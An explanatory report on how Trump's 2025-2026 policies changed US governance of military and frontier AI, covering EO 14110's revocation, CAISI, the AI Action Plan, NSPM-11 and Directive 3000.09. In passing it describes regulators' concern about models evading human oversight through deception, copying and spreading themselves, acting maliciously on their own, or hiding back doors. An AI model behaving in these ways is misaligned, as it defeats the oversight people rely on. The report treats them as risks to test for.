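# How the 2025 US policy shift changed military and frontier AI governance

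## Military and frontier AI governance at the end of 2024

President Donald Trump changed US policy on artificial intelligence after returning to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, signed in 2023. Trump's administration then published an action plan based on competition with other countries, sped up the adoption of AI in the armed forces, and began rejecting international declarations of a kind that the United States had earlier supported or helped to write. These changes affected two efforts to set limits on AI, which were at rather different stages when Trump took office.

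One effort concerns military AI, meaning any AI that armed forces use, from payroll software to targeting. Most of the argument is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The other concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. People who want limits on frontier AI worry about misuse, such as using it to help make biological weapons, and about loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

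Whether 2025 made these efforts harder is a question about tractability, meaning how far additional effort on a problem is likely to change the outcome. Tractability is different from the strictness of existing rules. A country with weak rules may have a government eager to write better ones, in which case a few good proposals could matter a great deal, while a country with decent rules may have nobody in a position to improve them. Judging whether tractability rose or fell requires knowing who can approve a new limit, who can block it, what instrument (a law, an order, a treaty, a declaration) already exists to build on, and whether that instrument binds anyone. These factors often conflict. A limit that needs one signature can be adopted quickly, but the signer's successor can cancel it just as quickly. A treaty takes years and the agreement of dozens of governments, but is much harder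 to undo.

At the end of 2024 nearly everything the United States had on either agenda was of the one-signature kind.

### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covers jobs, privacy and civil rights, but the important part for frontier AI is a few paragraphs about what it calls a "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that works across many contexts and performs well, or could with easy changes, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight "through means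 of deception or obfuscation". A presidential order had thus listed loss of control alongside bioweapons, though people sometimes describe it as a concern that Washington had never taken up.

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require ongoing reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers, who held the finished model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to draw out dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until NIST issued it, companies had to share any results on a shorter list of dangers, which included a model's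 ability to copy and spread itself.

The order defined models by capability, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, so the order also set a provisional test that a company could apply in advance. The reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The higher threshold was above outside estimates for every model on the market in October 2023, so in practice it applied to the next generation. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster whose theoretical capacity for AI training reached 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the rule covered machines that could complete a reportable training run in weeks or months.

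Companies had to report all of this to the government, but they did not need its approval. The reporting section did not let officials block a training run or hold back a release, however bad the test results.

The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defense. The Act let Biden impose the duty on private companies without a new statute. But because the duty came from his use of the Act and Congress had not written it into law, a later president could end it. Trump did so at once. A new order in the Federal Register (2025) for 31 January already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" and tells officials to review everything their agencies had done under it.

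Government testing of models had an even weaker basis. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the order. A year later, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) gave the clearest definition of the institute's role, making it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing frontier models before and after release. The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their public release. The institute was to check whether the models could aid offensive cyber operations, help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior on their own, or automate the building of other models with such capabilities. The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency and for nuclear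 threats to the Department of Energy.

The testing was voluntary, and the target of two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The 180-day period ended on 22 April 2025, and the institute's first report to the president was due that July, so the winner of the election would either receive it or decide not to require it.

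The White House could respond to people who wanted limits on frontier AI without Congress, and it had done so. Its actions had produced a flow of information to the government and a small office that was learning how to test models. Congress had passed no statute that limited frontier models. Export controls on advanced chips, which the outgoing administration widened again in January 2025, restricted foreign buyers but did not limit what American developers could build.

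### Directive 3000.09 and the list of prohibited uses

The rules on military AI were older and had already lasted through changes of president. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 under President Barack Obama. It stayed in force through Trump's first term, and the Pentagon reissued it under Biden in January 2023. An official quoted by the Department of Defense at the time called the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

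The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, though news reports have often treated the directive as a ban. It adds that senior officials have said the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. The central requirement, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

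How much human judgment the directive requires depends on the meaning of "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. The judgment can also come before the moment of attack. On this reading, a commander exercises it by deciding when, where and why to send out a weapon that then picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. It also said the directive leaves room for the United States to keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons as long as it follows existing law, internal process and ethical principles. This is a fair description of the text, and the Pentagon would probably agree and say it left that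 room on purpose.

The directive is stricter about procedure. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and a similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it. Testers must establish that the weapon works against an enemy who is adapting to it. They must also confirm that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, breaks off or prompts the operator for more input. If the system changes, for instance because its software continues to learn, it must be tested again.

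Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review because a human has selected their targets. Some operator-supervised defensive systems that fire only at objects are also exempt, such as a ship's guns used against a salvo of incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and could also rewrite the directive, since deputy secretaries issued both the 2012 and the 2023 versions.

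The directive's scope is also narrow, excluding cyber operations and mines. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not the CIA, which has a long record of using armed drones abroad. No government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in border control or policing.

Congress had put a little statutory weight behind all this. It attaches many measures to the defense authorization act, the law that sets US defense policy each year. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, as the Congressional Research Service reports, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and give the reasons. The act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous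 weapons, to run through 2029. Congress would therefore hear about a rewrite, though it had reserved no say over one. (Trump ordered an update in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded NSM-25.)

Biden's October 2024 memorandum came with a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied more broadly than the directive, covering every agency that uses AI in national security systems, and it lists nine prohibited uses. The best known bars agencies from using AI to take humans out of the actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies also may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or political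 identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status.

The list is less strict than the word "prohibited" suggests, and only the nuclear item is close to an absolute ban. Two items forbid only what is already "unlawful". Others set conditions on use. For example, an agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it has tested the system rigorously and the system is overseen by trained staff who are accountable for the estimates.

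The framework also set rules for "high-impact" uses that it did not prohibit, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action. By late April 2025, agencies had to weigh the benefits and risks of these uses in writing, test the systems in realistic conditions, and train operators not to over-trust them. The White House left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09, so the framework added little to the rules on autonomous weapons themselves. It created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and a meeting of deputies at the National Security Council could amend it without the president's signature.

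### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Biden administration also tried to persuade other governments to adopt practices much like its own, through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and unveiled in The Hague in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through its ten measures one by one. Shawn Steene worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon and helped to develop the text, so the commentary is a good guide to what the drafters meant, but it is also sympathetic to the declaration.

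Governments that endorse the declaration commit to carrying out legal reviews of military AI, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, testing systems throughout their life cycle, and being able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments deliberately resemble Directive 3000.09, and Steene and Jenks cite the directive's reviews as an example of senior oversight. They also note that the declaration is not legally binding and adds no obligation under international law. It calls for development to be "transparent" to a country's own defense staff, but gives outsiders no right to inspect it.

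Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), there were 54 when the State Department hosted their first full meeting in March 2024, and they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. By late November 2024 the total was 58, four more than in March, which might mean that most of the willing states had already signed.

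The declaration first appeared at the 2023 summit in The Hague, which began a series of intergovernmental summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each summit ends in a non-binding text that governments may endorse. The Netherlands hosted the first, and South Korea hosted the next in Seoul in September 2024. The United States endorsed both texts. This format made progress easier because no government could stop the others from signing, but a signature committed a government to very little and could be withdrawn with little consequence.

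### The CCW and the vote of December 2024

Campaigners wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. For ten years they had sought them mainly in Geneva, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which governments restrict particular weapons. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and assigned the subject to a group of governmental experts in 2017. The group's task is to draw up a "set of elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

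The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal that every other member supports. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as states that have repeatedly used this rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. By September 2026, 70 members, a majority of the convention's parties, favored moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough to open them.

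That is why Austria and others took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto. But Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and a treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it. If the countries with the most advanced weapons programs stayed out, the treaty might shape opinion without limiting their weapons. Supporters of the CCW route argue that a rule Russia and the United States accept is worth more than one they ignore, but ten years of talks in Geneva had not produced such a rule.

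The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It passed another, Resolution 79/62, on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favor of the 2024 resolution. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those that abstained.

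The UN resolution on autonomous weapons took a small step by setting up informal consultations in New York during 2025, open to all states and to outside organizations. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the consultations would last two days. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who had done much to bring the resolution about, told Klare that he regretted their brevity and the lack of a clearer focus on writing international rules.

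Human Rights Watch blames that outcome on a few states, "notably the United States", which vigorously opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch co-founded the main campaign for such a treaty and is not a neutral source, but its account is consistent with the US government's statements over many years that it did not support a ban. In a March 2018 paper, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

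The Biden administration had already objected to negotiating a treaty, so Trump had no American support for one to withdraw when he took office. Under Biden, the United States had still been willing to keep talking and to vote with 165 other countries. The American vote changed in 2025.

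## January to June 2025: the AI order is revoked

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a general order that cancelled Biden's directives in bulk. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) opens with complaints about diversity programs, open borders and "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in government. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* puts the total at 78 cancelled orders and memoranda.

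Trump explained the AI decision three days later, in Executive Order 14179. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It describes some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" occurs once in the Federal Register text (2025), in the title of the order Trump had just revoked.

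Guidance and agreements that agencies had made under Biden's order could stay in force after it was revoked, until an agency withdrew them. Trump therefore told three of his advisers (on science and technology, on AI and crypto, and on national security) to review everything agencies had done under that order and identify anything that might conflict with the new policy or obstruct it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump's order set no deadline for the review and did not require the advisers to publish their findings.

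The order told officials to review all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models but to remove only those that were obstacles, and many survived. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, overstates the order by writing that it told officials to end all of these measures.

### The reports on training runs

After the revocation, companies no longer had to report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department. Biden's White House had announced in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. That September, the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

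The department had also proposed, but not finished, a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Biden had based that part of the order on emergency economic powers, which is probably why Trump had to notify Congress when he revoked it. Trump reported the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House dated 17 March 2025, citing the two main emergency powers laws (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

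The reporting duty ended at about the time it would have started to matter. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, and outside estimates put its training at several times the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies had to report plans as well as finished models, so the Biden administration may have learned something about that generation of models before it left office. Companies no longer had to report anything about later generations under the order.

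A future president could impose the duty again in the same way, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

### The budget office memoranda

In Executive Order 14179, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to bring two of its memoranda into line with the new policy. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 covered how they buy it. OMB replaced them 70 days after the order, on 3 April 2025, with M-25-21, on use, and M-25-22, on purchasing.

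The new memoranda keep more of the old ones than the talk of removing barriers would suggest. M-25-21 merges M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into one category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems before using them, write impact assessments, monitor the systems in use, train their operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies also keep their chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses. OMB dropped the duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. M-25-22 adds a preference for American products.

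The guidance remained recognizable after the review partly because Congress had required guidance of this kind in laws passed in 2020 and 2022, so OMB could rewrite it but not drop it. No other item on the list was required by statute. But the memoranda had never done much for military or frontier AI governance. They govern what agencies do with AI, affect developers only as sellers to the government, and exclude national security systems.

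### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The 2023 order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced two days after Biden signed it. Revoking the order therefore did not close the institute, but it left the staff unsure what their job was now. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, the same month the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

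On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that for far too long people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. But companies had always worked with the institute voluntarily.

CAISI kept most of this work. It stayed inside NIST, remained the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and went on studying cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks and to examine foreign models for back doors and other hidden behavior. The department also told CAISI to help resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

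The department did not include loss of control among the risks it named. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which was still in force, had directed the same office to test for malicious behavior by models acting on their own. CAISI had both sets of instructions for the next year, though it must have been fairly sure which one its superiors cared about.

The testing agreements survived too. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed them in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint test results for one model from each company. The agreements did not depend on Biden's order, and they passed to CAISI along with the staff who knew how to run the tests. The administration could therefore build on existing work when it took a new interest in testing frontier models in 2026.

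### Two readings of the revocation

Critics say the revocation was a serious loss because it ended the federal government's only source of information about frontier training. Others reply that the order consisted mostly of agency reports and voluntary steps by companies, many of which were already complete.

The mandatory reports were the federal government's only window into frontier AI training. They covered things that a tester can't learn from a finished model, such as a company's training plans and its security. No other federal instrument required companies to disclose this, and the administration did not replace the requirement in 2025. Officials could still examine new models from two leading companies under the testing agreements. The reports had only ever informed officials, without giving them the power to stop anything.

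Most of the work required by the order was finished before Trump revoked it. The Biden White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions that the order required in its first year. Revoking the order could not undo finished studies, and guidance that NIST had already published, such as its July 2024 document on the risks of generative AI, remained available. But some important work was unfinished, including NIST's guidance on preventing the dangerous misuse of powerful models, which was still a draft.

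Counting the order's actions is misleading because it gives a one-time study as much weight as the standing reporting duty on every company that trains a very large model. That duty was one of the few parts of the order that bound private companies and was meant to continue. It was probably the most important part for frontier AI, and it was the part that disappeared. Campaigners who hoped Congress would write the duty into law, or build a licensing system on it, lost a working example they could have cited.

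The effect on military AI was much smaller. Biden's order had been the main federal instrument for frontier AI, but the rules on autonomous weapons came from a Pentagon policy that predated it by eleven years. Neither of Trump's January orders changed that policy.

### The 2024 national security memorandum

NSM-25, the memorandum on national security uses of AI, fell within the scope of the January 2025 review because Biden's order had called for it. Order 14148 also told the national security adviser to examine all of Biden's national security memoranda and, within 45 days, recommend which ones to rescind. NSM-25 survived both reviews and a second round of rescissions in March 2025.

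Trump ended NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, published by the White House, which "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance". That guidance would include the companion framework, which listed nine prohibited uses. Biden's list therefore formally applied to national security agencies for more than sixteen months under Trump, though this does not show how closely they followed it.

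NSPM-11 has no comparable list. It bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The surveillance ban mostly covers what is already illegal, a weakness it shares with parts of the old list. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it contains no replacement for Biden's rule on keeping humans in the president's nuclear decisions. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may address the subject.

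The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and required it to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other agencies, such as M-25-21. OMB had written M-25-21 for civilian agencies and expressly excluded national security systems, but it now became a model for the policy on those systems.

Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 loosened the rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is harsher and calls the language on constitutional rights "lip service". Klare, by contrast, reads the memorandum as a sign of growing caution because it requires rigorous testing and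 restricts surveillance. Much of the disagreement arises because Small Wars Journal compares NSPM-11 with Biden's memorandum, while Klare compares it with Trump's earlier directives, which contained almost no such requirements.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon did not amend its directive on autonomy in weapons during 2025. In mid-August 2026, its official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023 as current and recorded no changes to it. "DoW" stands for "Department of War", which the Pentagon has used as a secondary name since September 2025.

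By then a revision was due. NSPM-11 had given the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and had ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review gives officials a regular chance to tighten the rules as well as loosen them, though all of those officials work for the Pentagon.

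An update to the directive could matter a great deal without changing the review process, because the definitions determine which weapons go through it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are normally exempt from the senior review, may attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that these examples don't resolve. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones start searching the area for them one by one.

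It is unclear whether the operator still counts as having selected those targets. If so, the swarm is semi-autonomous. If not, it is choosing its own targets, and a weapon designed to do that needs senior approval. A slightly looser definition of a target group could therefore exempt whole classes of weapon from that review. CSIS raises the separate problem that software increasingly finds and chooses targets before anyone launches a weapon. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software too.

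The Pentagon's public account of the directive does little to clarify it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this and sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that choose their own targets. Just Security concludes that the military does not currently authorize offensive weapons of this kind, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying them.

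Some Democrats in Congress feared that the update would weaken human control, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what changes the department was considering. Michael Horowitz, who handled the previous revision as an official under Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, whatever happened to the text. He thought Congress had a better opportunity to act by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

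## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan set out for each agenda

In Executive Order 14179, Trump also told his advisers to write an action plan for AI. They published it on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Three of them signed it: Michael Kratsios, the science and technology adviser; David Sacks, the AI and crypto adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

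The White House had asked for public comments first. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed them in *The White House AI Action Plan* shortly before the plan's release. He said that more than 8,000 people and organizations had replied and that almost all of them thought NIST could be a good overseer, which sounds like an exaggeration. The plan gives NIST a great deal of work but no power over companies.

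The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan has three pillars. The first is innovation, which covers deregulation, research, and the use of AI in business and government, including the Pentagon. The second is infrastructure, mainly data centers, chip factories and electricity. The third is international diplomacy and security, which covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. It also includes testing models for dangerous capabilities.

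The plan is a set of recommendations, not a law or an order. Each topic ends in a list of "recommended policy actions", most of which name a lead agency, but the plan sets no deadlines and provides no money. An agency could ignore it without breaking any rule, and it imposes no duties on companies. The entry in the public policy database AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), misleadingly marks it as "enacted". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, described it better in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

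Three executive orders came out with the plan, and these do bind agencies. According to Tech Brew (2025), they cover technology exports to allies, faster data center construction, and ideological bias in models. In comments her think tank published that week, Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that all three orders served the parts of the plan that promote American AI, and asked whether the security parts would get orders too.

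The order on bias, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, includes a small transparency measure. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but a company can meet the neutrality test by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or evaluation results. Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought this disclosure could help the public. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, she also warned that officials could use a vague idea of "ideology" to shut out particular developers or suppress ethical safeguards. The rule applies only to companies that sell to the government, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

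### Proposals for frontier AI

The plan gave CAISI a prominent role, mentioning it 17 times by IAPS's count, though its survival had been in doubt until early June. The White House wanted CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for risks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also wanted CAISI to look for back doors in adversaries' models and to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

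Most of this continued work that CAISI was already doing. The plan omitted loss of control, as CAISI's June instructions had, and mentioned malicious behavior only in connection with foreign systems. Testing remained voluntary, and the White House did not bring back the mandatory reports on large training runs.

The research proposals went further than most people expected. The White House recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, lead a program on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a particular output), methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness against inputs designed to make them fail. People worried about loss of control had wanted this research for years, but the White House justified it on military grounds, arguing that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense or other settings "where lives are at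 stake". Breaking Defense, a trade publication, added that unpredictability makes generative AI hard to trust even when the stakes are lower.

The plan's biosecurity section comes closest to a binding safety rule. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The government would enforce this, whereas existing policy relied on suppliers to attest that they complied. The rule would place duties on research institutions and their suppliers but no new ones on AI companies.

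The White House told officials to "explore" location features that could show whether advanced chips had ended up in countries of concern, a word that commits nobody to anything. Onni Aarne, an IAPS consultant who had co-written an early report on the idea, thought exploration could still include a trial with Nvidia in countries where smuggling is common.

The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, makes frontier AI harder to limit, because developers can't recall these models or stop others from removing their safeguards. The White House called the choice to release one "fundamentally up to the developer" and proposed cheaper access to computing for startups and academics. This policy was closer to Biden's than it looks. In a 2025 commentary for the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, Caleb Withers noted that a Commerce Department agency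 had also praised open models in 2024 while declining to rule out future restrictions. He thought the plan arguably left the same option open.

The White House also wanted agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding it AI-related funding, while respecting "prudent" state laws. Bullock found hardly any such funding that agencies could withhold. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS expected the amount to grow as the government used more AI.

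### Proposals for military AI

According to the defense section, the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its military lead, while making sure the systems are secure and reliable. The Pentagon was to identify the AI skills it lacked, train people in them, and turn the senior military colleges into centers of AI research and teaching. It was also to list tasks that AI could automate and, once a task had been automated successfully, try to make the change permanent as quickly as practicable.

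The plan also proposed agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. The military depends partly on commercial data centers, so without such agreements it might have to compete with other customers during a war.

The White House also recommended an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground", starting with a study of what such a facility would need. It could matter for autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test realistically before fielding. Better test facilities might make the Pentagon's review more thorough, or only faster. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS wanted the proving ground to include frontier-model test environments, which did not exist at the time, and a formal way for outside experts to supplement vendors' own evaluations.

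The plan does not mention autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 or human judgment over the use of force. It left the existing rules in place and told the Pentagon to keep refining its "Responsible AI" frameworks and toolkits. But it changed what officials would measure by telling the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare American adoption of AI with that of rivals, and to adapt their own efforts in response. The White House did not ask for similar reports on accidents or civilian harm.

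In a passage on diplomacy that affects both agendas, the White House complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct". Michael Depp of CNAS read this as an old American skepticism of UN rules, expressed more harshly, and observed that the United States had proposed vague codes itself, including the 2023 Political Declaration. He is right that the skepticism is old where treaties are concerned, but Biden's officials had worked hard on the voluntary texts that the White House now disparaged.

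### How safety researchers and advocates received the plan

Many people in AI safety were relieved by the plan. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that expectations had been "rock bottom" and that almost everyone its writer had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute saw steps in the right direction but also a "missed opportunity" to talk about loss of control. They and others liked the interpretability research, the role for CAISI, the chip controls and the biosecurity section.

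The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case for the plan in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He found the rhetoric terrible but thought readers should judge the proposals instead. He argued that, at current levels of investment, safety work also helps a country that only wants to win the AI race, because nobody can rely on a system that behaves unpredictably. Even an administration with no interest in catastrophic risk therefore had reason to fund alignment research and model testing. He found it hard to imagine these officials approving anything much better, but he questioned how CAISI would get to test models before their release and what the government would do if it found something dangerous.

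Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly with *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* in the comments on the forum's copy. He argued that because the plan has almost no legal force, its rhetoric is what matters. In his view, most of the recommendations are vague, so officials will interpret them in light of the plan's main message, winning a race. He thought they would find it easy to drop safety measures that get in the way and to add new measures that speed things up. He would have preferred a muddled order like Biden's, or no plan at all.

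Habryka also objected to several of the proposals themselves. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and he considered this bottleneck the best hope for a future agreement to slow down AI development, because governments could enforce a limit there. He thought building more chip factories would weaken that hope. He opposed faster adoption in the Pentagon because he did not want a military arms race. Mowshowitz replied that the prospects for a treaty were no worse than they had been a week earlier, though he later agreed that he should have said more about the rhetoric.

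Some who welcomed the plan shared part of this worry. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS wrote that the plan, by focusing on beating China, played down the danger of losing control of AI, which both countries face. They suggested that the two governments might need to agree on guardrails, such as continuing to build models that reason in human language, which people can read and check.

Consumer and privacy groups were more hostile, mostly for other reasons. *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025) called the plan a decisive turn away from oversight. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) accused the administration of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment, and of reviving parts of a ban on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action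 Plan*, dozens of privacy and AI safety groups had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" before the administration released its own.

The two camps were partly using different baselines. The plan was a retreat from Biden's order, since it put no reporting duty on developers, but an advance on the previous six months, when the administration had offered no safety agenda. Both camps said little about autonomous weapons. When safety researchers did discuss the defense measures, they mostly asked whether the systems would be reliable and secure.

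### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The most detailed public audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which counts 103 recommendations. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. The center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Some of that work may be secret, especially in defense.

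The center's published account covers some of the frontier and defense items in detail and leaves others out:

| Recommendation | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Frontier AI** | |
| CAISI tests of models | Active. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. |
| DARPA-led research on interpretability, control and robustness | No result reported. |
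| Enforced screening of synthetic DNA orders | No new mechanism found. The 2024 rules, based on attestation, still applied. |
| Data sharing on suspicious DNA customers | No mechanism found. |
| Location checks on chips | No result reported. |
| Wider access to computing | Partial. A national program had supported more than 600 research teams, but the proposed market for computing did not exist. |
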